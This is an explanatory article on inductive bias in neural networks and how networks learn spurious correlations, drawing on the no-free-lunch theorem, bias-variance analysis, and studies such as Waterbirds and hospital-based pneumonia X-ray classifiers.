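# Inductive Bias in Neural Networks and the Learning of Spurious Correlations

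## How a network learns from examples, and why examples alone are not enough

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It might take a photograph and return a label such as "duck", or take the start of a sentence and return a guess at the next word. Engineers supply examples with the right answers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the network's answers match, so nobody writes down the rule that connects input to output. But many different rules can fit the same examples and still give different answers in new cases. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner end up with one of these rules rather than another. The rule often relies on a *spurious correlation*, an association that holds in the training examples but not everywhere that people want to use the network. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues,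 2020) describes a network that seems to classify cows well until the cow stands somewhere other than on grass.

Networks learn accidental patterns partly because they are flexible enough to fit nearly any pattern. This flexibility is called "low bias", but a network that can represent nearly any rule may still strongly favour some rules over others. When the cow and the grass fit the examples equally well, only such a preference can determine which one the network uses.

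### Fitting a function to labelled examples

A labelled dataset is a list of pairs. Each pair holds an input xᵢ, say the colour values of all the pixels in a photograph of a bird, and a label yᵢ, say "waterbird" or "landbird". The network is a function f(x; θ), where θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, the *parameters*. Networks for images often have many millions of them. Every setting of θ gives a different rule for turning photographs into labels, and to compare the rules one needs a measure of error, the *loss*. Peyré (2025), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes the total over the dataset as

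E(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is typically the squared difference between output and label. If 1 stands for "waterbird" and the network outputs 0.9 for a photograph of a duck, the loss on that photograph is 0.01. An output of 0.2 costs 0.64. Choosing the rule with the smallest total (or the smallest average, which comes to the same thing) is *empirical risk minimization*, the standard way to train a classifier.

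Nobody can try every setting of θ. *Gradient descent* begins with some setting and improves it in small steps:

new θ = old θ − τ ∇E(old θ).

The gradient ∇E lists how steeply the loss rises when each parameter increases slightly. Subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the step size τ controls how far. Full gradient descent computes these slopes from the whole dataset before every step, which is slow for large datasets, so engineers normally use the *stochastic* form. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this form, which averages the slopes over a small random batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats with another batch. Mathematicians have a thorough theory of where the process ends up when the function depends linearly on its parameters. Peyré notes that the question remains largely open for deep networks.

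These formulas depend only on the loss. If a duck's outline and the lake behind it both help lower the loss, training can use either.

### Two kinds of test

High accuracy on the training examples proves little, since a lookup table would achieve it too. Engineers therefore hold some examples back as a test set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) informally defines three outcomes: a network *overfits* if it does well on the training set but badly on the test set, *underfits* if it does badly on both, and *generalizes* if it does well on both.

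The test set usually comes from a random split of a single collection, so training and test examples follow the same probability distribution. Such a test is called *in-distribution*. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical mathematical guarantees, which link a learner's error on its training sample to its error on new cases, assume this shared distribution. An *out-of-distribution* test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, so these guarantees no longer apply.

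Geirhos and colleagues show the difference with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can separate these pictures: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when they broke the link between location and category, its accuracy dropped to chance because it had learned to go by location. In-distribution testing could not have exposed this, since all three rules pass such a test. Location was a *shortcut*, meaning a feature that helps to predict the training labels, that the network relies on, and whose relation to the label fails in other settings of interest.

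### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a more realistic example that has become standard. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear against the matching background. The bird is the *core feature*, whose relation to the label holds in every setting of interest, and the background is a shortcut the network could use instead.

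If the background matches the bird in 95 of 100 photographs, the rule "water behind the bird means waterbird" classifies 95% of them correctly. If the background matches in only 5, the same rule classifies 5% correctly. A rule based on the bird itself classifies 100% correctly in both cases.

The real training set has 4,795 images in four groups. The background matches the label in the two *majority groups*, which contain 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The two *minority groups* contain 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary empirical risk minimization to train a ResNet-50, a common image network, which had already been trained on other photographs. After 300 passes through the data, it classified every training image correctly, including those in the minority groups. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group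 weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

A network that used only the background would have scored zero on the minority groups, and one that used only the bird should have done about equally well on all four groups. This network evidently used both. How much a network relies on each also depends on the details of training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after a single pass through the data, accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give. With other settings, Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, obtained 74.9%. They then removed the minority groups from the training set, so that bird and background agreed in every example, and worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%. The network's labels in that group therefore followed the background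 about two times out of three, even though nothing in the training examples could separate the two cues.

### Sixty-four rules that fit

The five mismatched photographs in the imagined hundred do not force the network to go by the bird. The rule "go by the background, except in these five photographs" also gets all 100 right, but it would fail on 95% of new photographs in which the proportions were reversed.

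In a smaller case, we can count the possible rules. Suppose a learner labels birds using only three yes/no cues: whether the bird has webbed feet, whether there is water behind it, and whether the light is bluish. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses a similar example, with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not. Three cues make 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A rule assigns one of two labels to each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

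Now suppose the training set contains only two kinds of photograph: those with "no" on all three cues, labeled "landbird", and those with "yes" on all three, labeled "waterbird". These examples fix two of the eight answers and leave six free, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit them. The table shows four of these rules.

| Webbed feet | Water behind | Bluish light | Follow cue 1 (feet) | Follow cue 2 (water) | Go with the majority | Odd number of yeses |
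|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | land | land | land | land |
| no | no | yes | land | land | land | water |
| no | yes | no | land | water | land | water |
| no | yes | yes | land | water | water | land |
| yes | no | no | water | land | land | water |
| yes | no | yes | water | land | water | land |
| yes | yes | no | water | water | water | land |
| yes | yes | yes | water | water | water | water |

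A duck in a forest in ordinary light (yes, no, no) is one of the six kinds of input that the training set leaves out. The rule "follow cue 1" labels it a waterbird, while "follow cue 2" and "go with the majority" label it a landbird. The 64 rules split exactly 32 to 32 on this input and on each of the other five. Each new kind of input added to the training set only halves the number of remaining rules. After seven of the eight kinds, two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth. For photographs with thousands of pixels, no training set comes close to covering the possible inputs.

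### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this kind of counting into what people now call the no-free-lunch theorem. Its simplest form assumes two labels and no noise. For any training set that leaves some inputs out, a learner's error is the share of those inputs that it gets wrong. Every learner's expected error is one half when averaged over all possible target rules, with each rule weighted equally.

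In the bird example, the two training examples leave six inputs unseen and 64 candidate targets. Whichever rule a learner picks, one target agrees with it on all six unseen inputs, six disagree with it on one input, 15 on two, 20 on three, 15 on four, six on five, and one on all six. The average is three errors, whether the rule is sensible or silly. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) pairs every success with an "inverse" case. The last two columns of the table show such a pair. "Go with the majority" and "odd number of yeses" agree on the training examples and give opposite answers everywhere else, so a learner that picks the majority rule gets every unseen input right if that rule is the target and every one wrong if the odd-number rule is.

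The theorem shows that all learning algorithms are equally good only when their performance is averaged over all target rules with equal weight, though people often take it to mean that they are equally good in general. Wolpert called all algorithms "equivalent, on average", as Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, but he stressed that he was making no such claim about practice in the real world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he writes that the theorems should "in no sense" count as advocating a uniform distribution over problems. To weight all target rules equally is to assume that the examples so far carry no information about the next one, and in such a world nobody could learn anything. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* to show that real data are different. If labels are uniformly random,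 at most one labelling in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the plain list. Yet the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried to well below the length of the list.

Wolpert replies that structure in the world does not by itself favour any particular learner; the structure has to suit that learner. His example is cross-validation, which chooses among algorithms by their accuracy on held-out data. He argues that without some assumption about which problems occur, we cannot even justify preferring it to "anti-cross-validation", which picks the algorithm with the worst held-out accuracy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that it is up to Wolpert to justify the uniform weights. They seem right, but their own replacement, which needs no weights, keeps the important conclusion that for any learner that works from data alone,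 there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well.

The theorem establishes that something besides the examples must have led the ResNet-50 to rely on backgrounds, but neither version explains why it did. The theorem averages over all targets, so it gives no reason to expect a network to use water rather than feathers, or the reverse.

### Inductive bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell had already concluded in a 1980 report on the need for biases in learning that a learner without bias cannot generalize. In the example of the 64 rules, a learner that favours none of them and lets them all vote gets a tie on every new input, so it can only repeat its training examples. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 survey, cite Mitchell's definition, under which bias is anything, apart from exact agreement with the training examples, that leads a learner to prefer one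 general rule to another. Bias in this sense is not a defect and has nothing to do with prejudice.

A learner's inductive bias is everything other than the training examples that makes it choose one rule over another. It may exclude some rules or merely rank those the learner can represent. Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the loss function, the optimization procedure and the training data. Mitchell's narrower definition leaves out the training data to separate what the examples contribute from what the learner adds. Under this narrower definition, the parameter values that a network like the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds brings from earlier training are part of its inductive bias.

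The stars and moons example shows how much a network's design can affect what it learns. The network that learned location was fully connected. Each unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before, so a white pixel at the top left and one at the bottom right are different inputs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. According to Geirhos and colleagues, that design would have kept it from learning the location shortcut from the same training pictures.

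## What "low bias" means for a neural network

Engineers often describe neural networks as "low-bias" learners, but Dietterich and Kong point out in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* that statisticians and machine-learning researchers use "bias" differently. To a statistician, bias is the error that remains after averaging a learner's outputs over many training sets. In machine learning, the word often means inductive bias, which can be a restriction on the rules a learner considers or a preference among them. A learner can have very little bias in one of these senses and a lot in another.

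### Statistical bias

Imagine training the same learner on many separate training sets and recording its output at one fixed input x. Write f(x; D) for the output after training on the set D, f̄(x) for the average output over all training sets, and g(x) for the correct answer (or the average label at x, if labels are noisy). Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, split the expected squared error into two parts:

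E[(f(x; D) − g(x))²] = (f̄(x) − g(x))² + E[(f(x; D) − f̄(x))²].

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the *variance*, which measures how much the output changes from one training set to another. The formula comes from writing the error as (f − f̄) + (f̄ − g) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because f − f̄ averages to zero over training sets.

A small example shows how the two parts trade off. Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, so the correct values are 1, 0 and 1. The observed labels at these inputs are p, q and r, and each is too high or too low by exactly 1, with equal probability. Three learners fit these labels by least squares. The first fits a straight line. The second fits a quadratic, a + bx + cx², which counts as high-degree here because it has as many coefficients as there are points. The third fits the same quadratic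 but adds a penalty of c² to the loss. The table shows what each learner does at x = 0, where the correct answer is 0, with figures rounded.

| Learner | Output at x = 0 | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | (p + q + r)/3 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Quadratic | q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic with penalty | 0.2p + 0.6q + 0.2r | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The line's output averages 2/3, since no line can fit the dip in the middle. The plain quadratic is right on average but reproduces all the noise in the middle label. The penalized quadratic is slightly wrong on average but has the lowest total error.

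### Restriction bias and preference bias

The line has a strong *restriction bias* because it cannot represent any curve. The two quadratics can represent the same functions, so they have the same restriction bias. They differ in *preference bias* because the penalty ranks flatter curves higher. Sterkenburg and colleagues trace both terms to Mitchell's 1997 textbook.

More data can overcome a preference for certain functions, but not a restriction to them. With a hundred observations at each of the three inputs, the squared bias at x = 0 drops from 0.16 to about 0.0001 for the penalized quadratic but stays at 0.44 for the line.

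This only works if the data include inputs where the candidate rules differ. Suppose all the observations are at −1 and 1, with none at 0. Infinitely many quadratics now fit the average labels equally well, including the true rule y = x² and a flat line at height 1. The penalty selects the straight line every time, so the learner's output at x = 0 averages 1 instead of 0, and its squared bias there is 1. More observations at −1 and 1 reduce only the variance, which makes the learner more consistently wrong at x = 0 even though it can represent the true rule.

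The same problem arises when every training photograph shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. If a network always learns to classify by background, it will mislabel a duck in a forest no matter which of these photographs it was trained on. Its statistical bias on the duck photograph is therefore large, even though its restriction bias is weak.

### From flexible networks to random labels

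The idea that flexible networks have low bias goes back at least to Geman and colleagues. In one experiment, they drew points in a rectangle divided by a sine curve and trained small networks to tell which side of the curve a point was on. They varied the number of hidden units, the units between input and output, from 1 to 15. For each size, they estimated bias and variance from 100 training sets of 100 points each. As the number of units grew, bias fell and variance rose. With a sharp boundary, the 15-unit network had the lowest error. When they blurred the boundary by shifting points at random before labelling them, the network with one hidden unit did best.

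They concluded that low bias comes with high variance, so a network flexible enough for a hard task such as recognizing objects would need an impractical number of examples. Engineers would have to "prewire the important generalizations" instead. They used "low bias" to mean low statistical bias, which they achieved by weakening the restriction bias. Statistical bias and restriction bias fell together in their experiments, which may be why people so easily confuse them.

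Geman and colleagues also noticed that when a polynomial's degree exceeds the number of data points, many polynomials fit the data, and the one a learner reaches may depend critically on the algorithm and its starting point. They counted this as a source of variance, but it produces variance only if different training sets or starting points lead to different kinds of solution. If the algorithm keeps reaching the same kind, as the penalized quadratic does, the result is bias.

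By 2016, networks with far more parameters than training examples were classifying new images well, which the 1992 argument gave little reason to expect. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much such networks could fit. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships, and replaced every training label with a random one, keeping the step sizes and other training settings the same. The table gives accuracies for networks trained without any of the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting. Guessing gets 10% of test images right.

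| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

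Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fit training sets in which random noise replaced the pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fit 95.20% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were random, the networks still fit every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the patterns that remained and memorized the exceptions.

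Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can assign any values to n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line, which puts them in order, and gives each input a hidden unit that switches on just before it. The weights can then be set one after another, because each new unit changes the output only for its own input and later ones. For the CIFAR10 training images, which the researchers cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

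Restriction bias therefore cannot explain why these networks do well on true labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random-label result also rules out the explanation that training reaches only a small part of what a network can represent, because the same training procedure fit meaningless labels almost perfectly. The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. All four networks could fit nearly any labelling of these photographs and fit the true labels almost perfectly, so the gap between 50.51% and 85.75% must come from preference bias, that is, from which of the many fitting rules each network learned.

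Zhang and colleagues' experiments measured what a network can fit, and they do not show that networks have low *statistical* bias. A learner that can fit anything may still give the same wrong answer wherever its training data do not determine the answer.

### Wilson's soft inductive biases

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this should have been surprising. He calls a preference among rules a *soft inductive bias*, and he recommends combining a very flexible learner with a soft bias towards simple solutions rather than restricting what the learner can represent. His main example is a polynomial whose penalty grows with the power of x:

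loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ costs 512 times as much as an equally large coefficient on x. The polynomial uses high powers only when the data require them.

Wilson compared a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty on three problems of different complexity, averaging over 100 fits. The penalized polynomial matched or beat the other two on every problem and at every training set size. A 150th-order version gave reasonable curves for structured data and could also fit pure noise perfectly, much as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did. Wilson calls the bias-variance "trade-off" a misnomer because such a model can have both low bias and low variance.

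The same approach works for network design. One could keep all the connections of a fully connected network and penalize departures from the convolutional pattern, rather than building that pattern in. Such a network would normally treat a star the same wherever it appeared, but could still learn to use location if that helped fit the data. Wilson cites earlier work on predicting properties of molecules, in which a soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as building the symmetry in. Where the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, the soft version did much better.

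He also rejects the assumption that more flexible learners must have weaker inductive biases. Adding parameters lets a network represent more rules, but he argues that, among the parameter settings that fit the data, it also increases the share that give simple rules. Larger networks may therefore be more strongly biased toward simple rules. Measuring simplicity is a separate problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that a preference for simple rules is itself a substantive assumption about the task.

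Wilson supports his account with a theorem that long predates modern networks. Before seeing any data, give each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. For a rule's error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The formula does not depend on how many rules the learner can represent, so a rule with a large weight and a low training error has a good guarantee regardless of how many other rules there are.

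But like the classical guarantees, this one covers only in-distribution error. On the 4,795 Waterbirds training photographs, classifying by background gives 5% training error. Suppose the background rule has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a rule that recognizes the birds themselves is more complicated and has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 14% for the background rule and 27% for the bird rule, even though the bird rule makes no training errors. Both guarantees hold for photographs with the same mix of backgrounds, but the background rule's guarantee fails if the mix reverses. Wilson's account explains well why flexible networks generalize in-distribution, but the preference that makes this possible can also favour a shortcut.

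### An argument in five premises

We can now state the usual explanation of shortcuts in full:

1. The network can represent both the core rule and the shortcut rule.
2. The training data barely distinguish them.
3. So a preference bias decides which rule, or which mixture of the two, the network learns.
4. That preference favours cues that are easy to extract.
5. Easy cues are often the ones whose relation to the label fails elsewhere.

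If all five hold, networks will often fail out of distribution.

Premise 1 concerns restriction bias. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not settle it, because it shows that a network can produce any labels on a finite sample, but not that the network can represent a rule for recognizing birds in new photographs. One could test the premise by training the same network on photographs whose backgrounds carry no information about the bird. If the network still failed to recognize birds in new photographs, no matter how many training photographs it had seen, premise 1 would be false and the remedy would be a different or more flexible network.

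In Waterbirds, premise 2 depends on there being few training photographs in which the bird and background don't match. Those few would still be enough to rule out the background rule for a learner that could represent only "go by the bird" and "go by the background". But a network that can memorize 50,000 random labels can easily follow the background rule and memorize the exceptions, so its flexibility contributes to the problem by making the exceptions weaker evidence against that rule. If networks still relied heavily on the background when a third of the training photographs contradicted it, premise 2 would be false in those cases, and something else would have to explain the reliance.

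The step to premise 3 assumes that the choice is systematic. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) counts even the initial weights and the decision to stop training early among the sources of inductive bias. But the choice could also be random. Geman and colleagues thought that a learner's answers far from its training data might be "to a large extent arbitrary". Training many networks on the same photographs from different random starting weights would test this. If about half relied on the bird and half on the background, the choice would be due to chance rather than a preference.

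We cannot predict shortcuts from premises 1 to 3 alone, even if all three are true, because a preference could just as well favour the core rule. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where we know the preference exactly. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights can fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, because each step adds only multiples of the training inputs to the weights.

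Suppose such a model has two cues, webbed feet and water, and the water cue is twice as large because water fills more of the picture. Every waterbird in the training set has inputs (1, 2) and label 1, and every landbird has inputs (−1, −2) and label −1. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. The weights (1, 0) use only the feet, and (0, 0.5) use only the water. Gradient descent from zero can move only along the direction (1, 2), so it ends at (0.2, 0.4). For a duck in a forest, with inputs (1, −2), the model outputs 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and so misclassifies the duck as a landbird.

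A second learner uses the same model and data but chooses the perfect fit with the smallest value of w₁² + 100w₂². Its weights are roughly (0.96, 0.02), and its output for the same duck is 0.92, which means "waterbird". Both learners can represent the same rules, and both fit every training example.

Premise 4 supplies the missing direction, which is that networks tend to use the easier of two equally reliable cues. In the linear model, the easier cue is the larger one. For a deep network, researchers need to measure ease without looking at which cue the network ends up using, because otherwise the premise is true by definition. With an independent measure, the premise would fail if networks regularly used the harder cue.

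Premise 5 is about the world rather than about networks. If the sizes of the two cues are swapped, so that the feet count for 2 and the water for 1, gradient descent still gives the larger cue more weight, but it now ends at (0.4, 0.2) and outputs 0.6 for the duck in a forest, which is correct. Waterbirds is not evidence of how often real tasks resemble the first version or the second, because it pairs birds with backgrounds by design. Testing premise 5 would require counting, across many tasks that people care about, how often the easiest cue stops working when the setting changes.

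## When a correlation counts as spurious

To count how often an easy cue stops working, researchers must decide which settings matter and what counts as failure in each, and they do not fully agree on these choices. For example, the background in Waterbirds is spurious under one 2026 definition but not under another.

### Features and settings

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a *feature* f as any function that turns an input x into a number. They measure its usefulness by the average of y·f(x), where the label y is +1 or −1. In a collection of photographs with equal numbers of waterbirds (+1) and landbirds (−1), a background feature could be +1 for water and −1 for land. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs, the feature's usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If it matches in 5%, the usefulness is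 −0.90. A feature that is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds has a usefulness of 1 in both cases.

A *setting* is a probability distribution over inputs and labels, such as the distribution of labeled photographs from one nature reserve. A feature's relation to the label holds in every setting of interest if the probability of each label, given the feature's value, is the same in all of them. A core feature must meet this condition. A feature's correlation with the label is spurious if it helps to predict the training labels but that probability changes in at least one setting of interest. A network relies on a feature if changing only that feature in the input changes the network's output.

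Training data can show whether a feature helps to predict the training labels, but not whether the correlation is spurious. Suppose two teams train networks on the same Waterbirds photographs, in which the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. One team will use its network only on more photographs from the same collection, where that rate will hold. The other wants to find seabirds that storms have blown inland. The correlation is spurious only for the second team, though both have the same training distribution.

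Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that if we wanted to classify the photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a random sample would contain that correlation. But if every waterbird picture happened to carry a photographer's signature, better sampling would remove the link.

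A correlation's strength also doesn't determine whether it is spurious. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this would exclude every shortcut that helps in training. Steinmann and colleagues object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Ye and colleagues' informal description works better: spurious correlations tend to change when real-world data shift.

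### Two definitions from 2026

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks:

P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core).

When people use the system, the two sides are equal, so the spurious part adds nothing.

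Their own application fits this well. They predict which of two optimization algorithms will do better on a problem, using statistics of the function that the algorithms try to minimize. Some algorithms only compare the function's values to see which is smaller, so stretching the scale without changing the order doesn't affect them, but it does change some of the statistics. A model that used all the statistics explained 85% of the variation in performance on the original test problems (R² = 0.85) but only 23% on stretched ones. A model restricted to statistics that stretching doesn't change explained 45% on both.

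In Waterbirds, however, the species determines the label, so once we know the species, the probability of "waterbird" is 0 or 1 regardless of the background. The background therefore does not count as spurious under this definition, even though the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained relied on it enough to misclassify 40% of the images in its worst group.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, look instead at what a trained model does when two features conflict. They take pairs of inputs and compute

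S = share of pairs the model labels alike − share of pairs whose true labels are alike.

They compute S once for pairs that differ only in the first feature and once for pairs that differ only in the second. If S is lower for the first set of pairs, the first feature is a shortcut relative to the second, and the *shortcut bias* is half the difference between the two values of S. The table shows this calculation for Waterbirds, with the background as the first feature and the kind of bird as the second.

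| Model | S, only the background differs | S, only the bird differs | Shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the bird | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Goes by the background | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Right whenever bird and background match, wrong on 40% of the others | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

This definition can include the background and gives a sensible measure of how much a model relies on it, but it is very broad. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that if a core feature exists and the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then some feature is a shortcut relative to the core feature. For example, unless the model always gives the same answer, we can treat its output as a feature, and the shortcut bias of that feature is always 1. By this standard, a network that mislabels a few blurred photographs for no systematic reason has a shortcut. The formula also leaves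 out the training data, so a shortcut feature need not have helped in training. The definition works best as a measure of reliance on a cue already identified on other grounds.

The disagreement over Waterbirds suggests that the choice of definition matters less than whether a correlate carries information about the training label that the core feature lacks. Such a correlate is *informative*, and any other is *redundant*. Networks can rely on both kinds, but for different reasons.

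### When the core feature is noisy

Suppose the photographs are so blurred that the bird's shape indicates the right label only 90% of the time, while the background still does so 95% of the time, and that the two cues err independently. In 1,000 photographs, both cues are right in 855 and both are wrong in 5. They disagree in the other 140, where the background is right 95 times and the shape 45 times. The best possible rule for this distribution therefore always uses the background, and it gets 95% right. If the backgrounds then reverse, so that they indicate the right label only 5% of the time, this rule gets 5% right, while a rule based on shape still gets 90%.

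Any learner that minimizes its error on the training distribution will use the background, so no preference bias is needed to explain this failure. More photographs from that distribution will only make the learner more certain to do so. Even if the shape were right 98% of the time, the background would still help. The best predictor would follow the shape, but with about 99.9% confidence when the background agreed and only 72% when it did not.

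D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example of what they call a *structural* failure. A network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink. But a network that helps to make the diagnosis will be given images of skin that no one has marked yet.

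### The hospital as a clue to pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that the hospital a chest X-ray came from can be an informative correlate of its pneumonia label. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861.

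A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals, NIH and Mount Sinai, scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

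The ability to recognize the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia network used that information in its predictions. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
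|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the networks did better on the hospitals they were trained on and worse in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks relied on the hospital to make their predictions, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because the data there included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

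This case meets both of Tanaka and colleagues' conditions. An X-ray does not settle whether a patient has pneumonia, and Mount Sinai's labels counted cases as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so in training the hospital gave information about the label that the lungs in the image did not. In Indiana every image comes from the same source, so the source cannot help tell patients apart.

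The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 makes the harm look larger than it was. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on each training hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, close to the scores there of networks trained on a single hospital. Most of the 0.931 came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which doesn't help a doctor at either hospital. In Indiana, the network did at least as well as the networks trained on a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

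### When the core feature settles the label

A network's reliance on a redundant correlate needs another explanation. If the bird's body determines the label and the network can recognize the body, the best rule for the training distribution ignores the background. If the network still uses the background, the cause is the finite training sample, the network's preference bias or chance.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that many real failures occur because the training procedure is *underspecified*, meaning that it can return many different networks that do equally well on in-distribution tests. They distinguish these failures from structural ones, in which the training distribution itself forces a network to use a spurious correlation, by comparing networks from the same procedure. Two such networks should have the same defects if the failure is structural, but may differ otherwise.

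Researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test (standard deviation 0.1 percentage points) and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images (standard deviation 2.4 points). A network's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated one.

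The same pattern appeared in ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random seed for their last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training set than on the ordinary test. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

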